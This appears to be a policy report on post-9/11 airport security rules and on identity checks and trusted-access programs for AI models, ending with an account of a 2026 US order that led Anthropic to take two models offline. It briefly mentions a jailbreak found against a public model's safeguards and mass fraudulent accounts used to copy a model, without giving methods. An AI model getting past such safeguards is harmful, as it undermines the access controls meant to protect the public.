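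Polling also shows support for limiting how capable AI becomes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey in which 64 percent said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in this result, and the 64 percent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might accept superhuman AI after convincing safety tests.

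These questions are about the technology and the companies that make it, so they can't show whether people would accept identity checks on themselves. The closest evidence from after 2001 is the lasting majority support for a national identity card. It is only a rough guide, because showing a card to a police officer is different from giving a passport to an AI company that also stores the user's conversations.

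After an AI-assisted attack, a politician who proposed limiting the most powerful models would already have most of the public on their side, at least in principle. Flying faced no comparable opposition in 2001, so the aviation precedent is a weaker guide to the choice between access controls and capability limits.

Low trust in government could push in the same direction. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who thought the government did a good job of protecting the right to vote fell from 84 percent in 2011 to 43 percent in 2021. If Davis and Silver are right, people this distrustful would hesitate to let the government monitor what they ask an AI system, however frightened they were. They might prefer a rule that restrains companies, though they would still have to trust an agency to enforce it.

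Support for AI rules may be shallow. The polls mostly leave out drawbacks that opponents would stress, such as losing ground to China or going without a better medical tool, and Davis and Silver's experiment shows how much one such argument can change people's opinions. An attack might matter more by making supporters care more than by adding to their number, since a majority that ranks AI far below the cost of living puts little pressure on Congress.

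Support that predates an attack has the advantage of not depending on fear. In 2002, about a year after 9/11, Gallup's figure had already dropped from 47 to 33 percent. If investigators took a year to show that a model had helped the attackers, Congress would start debating at about the same point. Support for AI rules could fall 14 points from its 2025 level and still be a large majority.

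## Which emergency rules lasted, and what ended the others?

Within a year of the attacks, Americans had become less willing to give up liberties, but most of the rules they had accepted lasted much longer. The table covers eleven well-known measures, several of which were adopted after later plots. Because it leaves out obscure measures, it can't show what share of all emergency rules lasted.

| Measure | Began | Trigger | Status in late 2026 | Reason for any change |
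| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No visitors at gates | September 2001 | September 11 | Relaxed for approved PreCheck members at 13 airports | TSA now vets visitors |
| Ban on small knives | September 2001 | September 11 | In force | TSA tried to relax it in 2013 and gave up |
| Large air marshal force | Late 2001 | September 11 | In force | – |
| PATRIOT Act roving wiretaps and business records orders | October 2001 | September 11 | Expired March 2020 | Sunset clause, then deadlock over renewal |
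| Ban on cigarette lighters | April 2005 | Shoe bomb, 2001 | Ended August 2007 | TSA said the searches distracted screeners |
| REAL ID | Passed 2005, enforced May 2025 | September 11 | In force | Long delays, mainly because states resisted |
| Shoe removal | 2006 | Shoe bomb, 2001 | Ended July 2025 | TSA credited better scanners |
| 3.4-ounce liquids limit | September 2006 | Liquid bomb plot, 2006 | In force, with an exception planned for some PreCheck members | Better scanners at some airports |
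| Full-body scanners as a routine check | 2010 | Underwear bomb, 2009 | In force | X-ray models withdrawn in 2013 over privacy |
| Quiet Skies | Early 2010s | Underwear bomb, 2009 | Ended June 2025 | Cost, lack of results and claims of political abuse |
| $45 ConfirmID charge | February 2026 | Travelers without a REAL ID | In force | – |

Four of the eleven have ended completely. The lighter ban lasted just over two years and the other three lasted more than a decade.

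### Shoes and liquids

The TSA did not make everyone take off their shoes until 2006, more than four years after Richard Reid's failed shoe bombing. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the rule on July 8, 2025. *The airport security revolution gathers pace* (Santana, 2025) reports that a pilot program had shown that the TSA's equipment could keep flights safe even if passengers kept their shoes on.

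Better equipment only partly explains why the shoe rule ended. The TSA had exempted passengers it considered low-risk for more than a decade, starting with PreCheck members in 2011 and soon adding young children and people aged 75 or over. The rule ended for everyone else under a secretary who said that month that she was questioning "everything TSA does".

The limit on liquids in carry-on bags began as a near-total ban, which the TSA imposed in August 2006 after British police uncovered the liquid bomb plot. Fortune (2025) recounts that the ban lasted about six weeks and strained airlines' baggage systems, because passengers checked suitcases just to bring their toiletries. The FBI and other laboratories had found that the amounts that fit in a quart-size bag could not blow up an airliner, so the TSA allowed containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 milliliters) in one such bag. The ban was too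 disruptive to keep, but passengers tolerated its replacement, which has lasted 20 years.

Some airports now have scanners that can check a full bottle, which makes the old limit on liquids unnecessary there. London's Heathrow Airport spent £1 billion on an upgrade and now allows containers of up to two liters, according to *Liquids Rules Are Finally Changing At Some Airports* (2026). In the United States, the old limit still applied in September 2026, though the TSA was considering an exception for some PreCheck members' water bottles, CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported. FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026) said the change would come to selected airports in the following months. The TSA did not have enough scanners or money to make the change nationwide, according to Katie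 Couric Media's *25 Years After 9/11, Airport Security Is Changing Once Again*.

### REAL ID

The 9/11 Commission recommended federal standards for identity documents because all but one of the hijackers had obtained some form of American identification, in some cases by fraud. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which requires states to verify an applicant's identity, address and legal status before issuing a license that federal agencies will accept at airports.

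The REAL ID Act's original deadline was 2008. More than 20 states passed laws or resolutions against the act, objecting to its cost and to what looked like a national identity card. The Department of Homeland Security repeatedly postponed enforcement, most recently because of the pandemic, and began it in May 2025.

Even then, travelers without an acceptable document could often fly after extra checks. Since February 1, 2026, they have had to pay $45 for a service called ConfirmID, in which the TSA tries to verify their identity by other means. Blue Grass Airport, in Kentucky, warns passengers that there is "no guarantee" the TSA will succeed. The charge makes the rule stricter for someone who has lost a wallet, but the government still does not require a REAL ID to fly.

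REAL ID would probably not have stopped the hijackers, who flew under their own names. A reliable ID helps only if its holder is already on a government watchlist.

### Wiretaps and Quiet Skies

Congress set 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. When the date approached, it debated them, added some safeguards and made 14 permanent. The other two covered roving wiretaps in intelligence cases and court orders for business records. Congress gave them new expiry dates and then renewed them several times.

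The business records power became controversial in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015 Congress banned that bulk collection but renewed the power itself. Both powers came up for renewal again in March 2020. By then many Republicans distrusted the FBI because it had surveilled a former Trump campaign adviser. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal bill, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the bill.

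The powers therefore lapsed without a majority voting to abolish them. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the deadline, and the lapse did not affect the separate law on roving wiretaps in criminal cases.

Quiet Skies ended by executive decision. The program used travel patterns to pick out passengers who were not on the watchlist, and air marshals secretly followed some of them. In 2018 *The Boston Globe* revealed that marshals were recording details such as whether a traveler fidgeted or slept. When Noem ended the program in June 2025, the department said the program cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single attack. Noem also accused the Biden administration of using it for political purposes. Tulsi Gabbard, who was Trump's director of national intelligence when the program ended, had complained in 2024 that marshals were following her.

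The department did not apply the same test to air marshals in general, although they cost several times as much as Quiet Skies and there is no public record of one stopping a terrorist attack since 2001. Quiet Skies was easier to end because the party in power had come to resent it and because Secure Flight still checked every passenger.

### Private screening in 2026

The largest challenge to the post-2001 system concerned who employs the screeners. Since 2004, airports have been able to use contractors through the Screening Partnership Program, but only 20 do, according to CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative* (2026). The largest is San Francisco, where contractors follow the TSA's procedures and use its machines, and most passengers don't notice the difference.

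Government shutdowns gave the administration a new argument for using contractors as screeners. Federal screeners had to work without pay for 43 days in late 2025. In *Testimony of Ha McNeill*, McNeill (2026) told Congress on the TSA's behalf that about 1,110 officers left in October and November, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. During the partial shutdown from February 14 to April 30, 2026, staff shortages left some passengers waiting for hours.

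Contractors could keep paying their staff during shutdowns, and airports that used them reportedly had shorter waits (Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *What to know about TSA Gold+*). But the head of Dallas Fort Worth, which has federal screeners, told Congress that his airport had avoided long lines too. Paying federal screeners during shutdowns would also fix the problem, without changing who employs them.

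The administration pursued two plans. One, in its budget for fiscal year 2027, would have required all small airports to use screening contractors. The screeners' union said this would raise the number of airports with private screening to about 220 of 440. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described it as putting the TSA on "the path to privatization". The TSA asked for $477.3 million to pay the contractors and expected to save $529.3 million on its own operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *TSA proposes over 8,000 job cuts to Congress in new budget*. The net saving of $52 million is less than half a percent of the agency's budget.

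The other plan, Gold+, began in May 2026 and was voluntary. It would have let contractors buy and maintain the screening machines as well as staff the checkpoints, while the TSA still set the standards. The TSA said this would free airports from "lengthy federal budget cycles", according to Aviation Week's *TSA Pushes Airports To Opt In To Privatized Security Screening*. The complaint about budgets was reasonable, given how slowly new scanners have reached American airports. David Cummins, Trump's nominee to lead the agency, called the existing private program "pro-worker" and said it did not threaten the future of the TSA's workforce (Yamat, 2026, *Trump’s pick to lead TSA calls private airport screening program ‘pro-worker’*).

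The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents about 47,000 TSA officers, argued that Gold+ would threaten their jobs and bring back the system that failed in 2001. Wimbish (2026), in *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past*, also compared Gold+ to that system. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) warned that private companies would cut pay to minimum levels and that airports would lose experienced officers.

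The comparison with 2001 is weak, because today's contractors must meet TSA standards and match federal pay and benefits. The worry about losing experienced officers is more serious, since an officer who has worked for 20 years might not want to start again with a new employer. The union also complained that the TSA had designed the program with little transparency, and it sued for the records.

Tampa and Charleston opted into Gold+ by July, while reports differed on whether Des Moines had joined or was only considering it. On August 24, Tampa announced it would keep federal screeners. Hours later, the TSA abandoned Gold+ before any airport had switched (Vasile, 2026, *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’*). The agency promised an "evolved" version of the older program but did not explain what that meant. A House subcommittee left the requirement for small airports out of its funding bill, according to AAAE's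 *Key Airport Priorities Included in House DHS Subcommittee FY27 Funding Recommendations*.

### Why do rules persist?

A common explanation for why such rules last is that officials get blamed for attacks but not for delays. If 600 million passengers a year each spent 30 seconds taking off their shoes and putting them back on, they would lose 5 million hours in total, but no single passenger would lose enough time to complain to Congress. If the TSA dropped the rule and someone then smuggled a bomb aboard in a shoe, people would blame the agency.

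This fits the shoe and liquid rules well, since each responded to a specific plot and lasted almost two decades or more. It also helps explain why the TSA attributed the end of shoe removal to better technology, since officials are less exposed to blame if they can say that security has not suffered.

Two smaller rules show the limits of that defense. In 2007 the TSA stopped confiscating cigarette lighters, which it had been collecting at a rate of about 22,000 a day, and said that screeners should concentrate on bombs. In 2013 it used the same argument to justify a plan to allow small pocketknives. Locked cockpit doors had made knives much less useful to a hijacker, but they did not protect flight attendants in the cabin. The attendants' unions, several airlines and many members of Congress objected, and the TSA dropped the plan after three months. The knife ban was harder to lift than the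 lighter ban because people associated knives with September 11.

If an attack had followed the lapse of the wiretap powers, each chamber and the president could have blamed the others. That may have made it easier to let the deadline pass, but it does not explain why the powers lapsed.

Another explanation is that jobs, budgets and suppliers grow up around a rule and create a lobby for keeping it. The TSA is certainly large. McNeill testified that its 61,000 essential employees were about 95 percent of its workforce, which implies a total of about 64,000. More than 47,000 are screening officers, according to Newsday. The administration requested $11.7 billion for the agency for fiscal year 2027, or about $13 for each passenger it screened in 2025.

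The administration wanted a smaller workforce. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) found that the plan had 5,364 fewer positions than the previous year's request. The Washington Examiner reported a cut of more than 8,000, measured against the temporary funding then in force.

The defeat of Gold+ fits the explanation, because a union with tens of thousands of members had a direct interest in stopping it. The air marshals' survival may fit too, since they have a poor cost-benefit record but their own budget and workforce. Congress also has a financial interest in the passenger security fee, part of which reduces the federal deficit. The 2027 budget proposed giving the whole fee to the TSA, which would provide another $1.68 billion, but similar proposals from this and earlier administrations have failed.

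Vested interests explain the shoe and liquid rules much less well. Companies sell travel-size shampoo because of the liquids limit, but there is little sign that they lobbied to keep it. Scanner manufacturers gain more from relaxing the limit, because airports must buy new machines first. The TSA itself now has fewer screening officers than the 56,267 it had hired by the end of 2002, although airlines carry over 50 percent more passengers.

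The last explanation is that few emergency rules have sunset clauses. In the table, only the PATRIOT Act powers had one. Congress made 14 of the original 16 sections permanent, and the other two expired after more than 18 years. Similarly, Congress let the temporary insurance program for airlines end but keeps renewing the one for other businesses.

A sunset clause therefore allows a rule to lapse if legislators can't agree to renew it, but doesn't make that likely. Without one, someone has to decide to end the rule. That can be legally easy, as when the TSA dropped shoe removal without a vote in Congress, but nobody had been required to consider doing so in the previous 19 years. If Congress passed emergency rules for AI after an attack, an expiry date would at least force it to reconsider them once investigators knew more about what had happened.

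### Did identity checks replace physical ones?

Changes since 2025 suggest that the government relaxes physical screening steps when technology can replace them, while it tightens identity checks. Travelers no longer have to remove their shoes, but REAL ID is in force and those without one must pay a fee. The planned exception for water bottles fits this pattern because it requires a new scanner and a PreCheck membership.

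The return of visitors to airport gates is the clearest example. Associated Press' *TSA brings back gate access for some people without plane tickets* (2026) describes a program that lets PreCheck members apply one to three days ahead for a free one-day gate pass. Visitors needed no identification before September 2001, but now the government must approve them by name.

The full table supports only part of this pattern. The lighter ban ended without any new technology. The knife ban remains even though scanners find knives easily, because detection was never the problem. Full-body scanners are a physical check that was added to the checkpoint. Quiet Skies is the strongest counterexample among the identity checks. It judged passengers by who they were and where they had been, and it ended a month after REAL ID enforcement began. The expired PATRIOT Act powers also concerned surveillance of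 particular people.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of this claim. The government has tightened the open identity checks that every passenger goes through, and has offered lighter physical screening to people who agree to more vetting. It has cut back some secret surveillance of selected people, which had fewer defenders once it became public. Even open identity checks can be slow to tighten, since enforcement of REAL ID took 20 years to begin.

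The TSA next plans to open new PreCheck lanes that use facial recognition, so that travelers need not show a boarding pass, according to ABC11's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026). The agency says it discards the scans it takes at checkpoints and does not use them for surveillance or law enforcement. Members of both parties want stricter rules for how it stores and protects the data.

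## How do identity checks on AI users work today?

The leading AI companies began checking some users' identities before an attack or a law forced them to. They check a much smaller share of their customers than the TSA does of air passengers. Most people can still use ChatGPT or Claude without showing an ID, but OpenAI has required one for certain models since 2025, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic began reserving their models' most advanced hacking abilities for users they have vetted. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks are based on those used in banking.

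### What banks do

Banks' identity checks owe much of their present form to September 11. The USA PATRIOT Act told the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens a bank account, and the rules took effect in 2003. A US bank now goes through five steps:

1. Identification: the bank collects a new customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, such as a Social Security number.
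2. Verification: it compares these details with a document such as a passport, or with independent records such as a credit file.
3. Risk rating: it asks what the account is for and who controls any company involved, then decides how closely to watch it. A business that handles a lot of cash gets more scrutiny than a teacher with a salary.
4. Monitoring: it uses software to find transactions that don't fit the customer's usual pattern.
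5. Reporting: if it suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it must usually send the Treasury a suspicious activity report within 30 days, and it may not tell the customer.

Financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. A bank has good reason to report too much, because it can face a heavy penalty for failing to report a criminal but none for reporting an innocent customer.

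Even the current rules might not have exposed the September 11 hijackers. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that the hijackers had opened bank accounts in their own names and that their transactions looked ordinary. No bank had filed a suspicious activity report about any of them before the attacks.

### Which steps have AI companies copied?

AI companies have copied the first four steps, though only for a minority of users. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a contractor called Persona for identification and verification. Persona collects a photo of a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what the company calls routine integrity checks.

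According to Persona, which sells identity checks, OpenAI thought asking everyone for an ID was excessive and decided to screen new users against sanctions lists instead. This resembles Secure Flight, but most users never show an ID, so they may be able to sign up under any name.

Trusted access is the AI equivalent of a risk rating. It gives vetted users abilities that companies withhold from ordinary accounts. The companies monitor requests with automated filters and often insist on keeping records of what vetted users ask.

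US federal law does not require AI companies to report suspicious customers, as it requires banks to, except in cases involving child sexual abuse material. The companies otherwise decide for themselves when to call the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold, and it later found that the shooter had opened a second account. A duty to report might have brought the first account to the police's attention, and a compulsory ID check might have prevented the second. But both would also affect many harmless people, and the banks' experience suggests that companies with a duty to report would send the police far more names than officers could investigate.

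### OpenAI

OpenAI's first ID requirement, in April 2025, applied to developers who use its API, the interface for building its models into other software. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that developers had to verify their organization with a government ID from a supported country to use the most advanced models. Each ID could verify one organization every 90 days. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organization. Businesses may also have to provide a registration number and official documents, which OpenAI can compare with government records.

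OpenAI probably had mixed motives for requiring identity verification. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the market research firm Forrester, suggests that OpenAI wanted to connect real identities to dangerous requests that slip past its safeguards, such as questions about how to commit acts of terrorism. Forrester also lists commercial reasons, including enforcing usage limits and protecting the models from copying.

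The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check verifies an organization, but not everyone who uses its account. A whole company could therefore gain access to a model after one employee shows a passport.

In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, for people who work in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company considers who is asking because a programmer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it can both ask a model to find the program's weaknesses. If the model refuses such requests, it obstructs the programmer too.

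Individuals who apply must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks their government ID, runs other KYC checks and considers signals such as device health. OpenAI also announced that from September 1, 2026, individuals would need a hardware passkey, a small physical device that stores the login credential, and later gave existing users until October 1. Nobody can copy the credential to another device, so a thief who learns the user's password still can't get into the verified account. However, the owner can still hand the device to someone else.

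Daybreak has two tiers. Blue, for individuals and organizations, loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work such as analyzing malware. Red, which only organizations can apply for, adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results of a test that counted how often models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

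| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

An individual who passes the identity check therefore gains almost nothing on the most dangerous tasks. Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, which the test did not measure, and whether it helps depends on the model. OpenAI says its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users.

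This differs considerably from the principle in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which said that the company did not want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and that objective methods such as "strong KYC" should guide access. But an ID proves who someone is and reveals little about what they intend, so for its most permissive models OpenAI still reviews organizations and their plans.

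### Anthropic and Google

In April 2026, Anthropic worried that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would make large cyberattacks more likely, so it chose who could use it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. This program, Project Glasswing, later added about 150 organizations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it also planned to give many more organizations similar abilities for specific defensive tasks. In June, a US order barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models interrupted access.

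By October security workers could apply for Mythos themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

- Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations. Individuals show a photo ID and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations that test defenses by attacking them with permission. A small testing firm without recognized credentials must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Organizations must also run background checks, and no more than 75 people can use the access.
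- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

All three tiers forbid certain activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are a form of hardening, while the vetting for Mythos is an access control that lets some people around them. The vetting is only as effective as the safeguards, because an attacker who can jailbreak Fable doesn't need to apply for Mythos.

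Anthropic can also share the model's benefits with people it has vetted less closely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. A customer of Anthropic's scanning tool can receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask Mythos to exploit them. This approach seems promising for tasks with a predictable output, but it would not help a researcher whose work requires open-ended questions.

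Google's closest equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which began in September 2026. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says it offers advanced Gemini models to "a trusted group" of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says priority goes to defenders such as healthcare providers and telecommunications services. The program looks more like the early Project Glasswing than a KYC scheme, since Google mostly selects institutions it already deals with.

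Google also limited the release of a specialized model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. In a test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it found 55 confirmed flaws and the ordinary version found 47, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. If that result is typical, Google was withholding a fairly modest advantage.

The table summarizes the main schemes.

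| Scheme | Who can get in | What they provide | What it unlocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI organization verification | API developers | Government ID, sometimes a selfie or business records | Certain advanced models and features |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Individuals: ID and a hardware passkey. Organizations: details of their security work | Fewer refusals on some models |
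| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Details of the organization and its planned work | Specialized cybersecurity models |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | ID, business details and a description of the work | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
| Anthropic Red Team and Specialized Access | Organizations | The same, plus proof of expertise and stricter security | Authorized offensive testing |
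| Google Fairwind | Selected partners | Google chooses them | Early use of advanced Gemini models |

OpenAI and Anthropic run similar schemes for biology. OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to show that their research fits their institution's mission. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA have asked customers similar questions for years.

### DNA sellers and cloud providers

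A laboratory can order a piece of DNA by sending the genetic sequence to a company that makes it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Either check alone would be weaker, since a buyer's reputation doesn't determine whether the order is dangerous.

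The US government has recommended such screening since 2010 but has not required every seller to do it. In 2024 the White House decided that federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that screen. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

The existing screening performed badly in at least one test. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, on behalf of an organization that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the fragments, which were harmless on their own. The disguise mainly tested the sequence checks, but closer attention to the customer should also have raised doubts.

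The US government came closest to requiring identity checks for AI in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud providers, which rent out the computers that train and run models. Providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, collect their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Americans would have faced questions too, because a provider can't know which customers are foreign without asking.

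The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the basis for the reporting requirement, but kept an order from the end of his own first term, which was the basis for the identity checks. No final rule seems to have followed. The proposed rule is a good example of a shelf-ready proposal because it has a detailed text and the authority for its main part, the identity checks, is still in place.

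The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had earlier published a narrower plan, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud providers would keep records only on customers above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to exempt most customers, and would report high-risk ones to the government. The plan's main advantage over export controls on chips is that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a sold chip is hard to recover.

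The plan would tell the government who is building the most powerful models, but it would not catch someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, because using a model takes far less computing power than training one. The plan is an access control, but a government would need much the same information about developers to enforce a capability limit.

### What can the checks achieve?

Identity checks are probably best at preventing large-scale abuse. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Requiring a different person's ID and selfie for every account would have made this much more expensive. A terrorist may need only one account, so the requirement is a much smaller obstacle to them.

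The checks can also exclude people the authorities have already identified. AI companies can screen against public sanctions lists, but apparently not against the much larger terrorist watchlist. Giving them the watchlist would help them find more suspects, but its errors would then also affect people's access to AI.

After an attack, a verified account could help investigators find out whether a hosted model had assisted a suspect. The prospect of getting caught may also deter some criminals, though it would not deter people like the September 11 hijackers, who expected to die.

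Trusted access also reduces false alarms, which are a problem in passenger screening too. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that about 800 million people used OpenAI's systems. Suppose 100 of them were planning mass violence, and monitoring caught all 100 but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others. OpenAI would have to investigate 80,000 innocent people, and only about one flag in 800 would be correct. Now suppose OpenAI restricts the dangerous ability to 10,000 vetted users, one of whom is a threat. The same monitoring would flag that person and about one innocent user.

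These numbers are invented, and the second case is too favorable because security researchers routinely do things that look like attacks. But even if monitoring wrongly flagged one vetted user in 100, the company would have about 100 innocent people to investigate, which is still manageable.

### Who could get through?

A person with no criminal record and a real ID can pass an identity check. Requiring proof of employment and expertise makes the check harder to pass, but some attackers have both. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the killer would have passed almost any check of identity, affiliation and research purpose.

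Attackers can also use someone else's identity. In 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona resident to prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies, partly by using 68 stolen identities. Employers usually check a new hire at least as carefully as an AI company checks a customer, and they talk to the person. Selfies and hardware passkeys make a stolen identity harder to use, but they protect less against a willing accomplice who passes the check and then shares the account.

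AI companies also know less about customers who reach a model through another business. OpenAI warned in April 2026 that on third-party platforms it might not be able to see who is making a request or why, and that it might restrict access there. An attacker who fails every check can still use an open-weight model.

Defenders of the checks mostly accept these points. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says they work alongside other safeguards. This defense is reasonable because a company can keep monitoring a vetted user and withdraw access if something looks wrong. But it depends on the quality of the monitoring, which outsiders have little way to judge.

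### Privacy and wrongful refusals

Checking IDs creates a collection of documents worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled disputes over users' ages. Anthropic says that Persona holds users' IDs and selfies, that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and that neither company may use them for marketing. Storing the documents with Persona keeps them apart from Anthropic's records of conversations, but one contractor now holds documents for customers of two of the largest AI companies.

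Users may not know how far the checking goes. DL News reported on an investigation that claimed Persona's software could add a person's cryptocurrency address to a watchlist and keep checking it indefinitely. It was unclear what would trigger this, or whether OpenAI told users it could happen. The claims don't show that this happened to any OpenAI user.

Identity checks also block some legitimate users. A developer complained in 2025 in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, that Persona had confirmed their ID but OpenAI had still refused access without explanation. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens. But OpenAI has admitted to a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals' Daybreak access and told them to apply again. Its support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the reasons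 for it.

Some people can't apply because Daybreak is not available in every region. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* adds that passkey devices may be hard to buy in some countries and hard for people with limited vision or dexterity to use.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, objects that each company sets its own tiers and asks what recourse people have if they are "on the wrong side of the line". This was a strong criticism when the paper appeared in mid-2026. Anthropic has since published fairly detailed criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but the companies still have no common standard.

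As the companies can point out, a refusal harms most users less than it might seem, since they keep access to the ordinary models. But a security researcher may need help with tasks that those models refuse.

The due process rights that travelers on the No Fly List won in *Latif* apply only against the government, not against a private company that turns away a customer. If Congress required the checks or officials decided who passed, rejected users would have a better case. Even then, they might lose, as the delayed travelers did in *Elhady*, because most of them could still use a chatbot.

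## What happened when the US barred foreigners from two AI models?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. It switched them back on after 18 days, with stronger safeguards and no check on nationality.

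### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. One change cut the time the government could examine a model before its developer shared it with anyone else, from up to 90 days to up to 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

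The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary system:

1. Agencies would develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers could give the government early access to these models and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who would get them next.

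Trump's order said that this part of it did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. But the order left intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model, with stronger safeguards on the publicly available Fable. Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected. The voluntary testing system did not exist yet.

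Relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic were already bad. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought contract terms that would bar the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

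Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a June 11 call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

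On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

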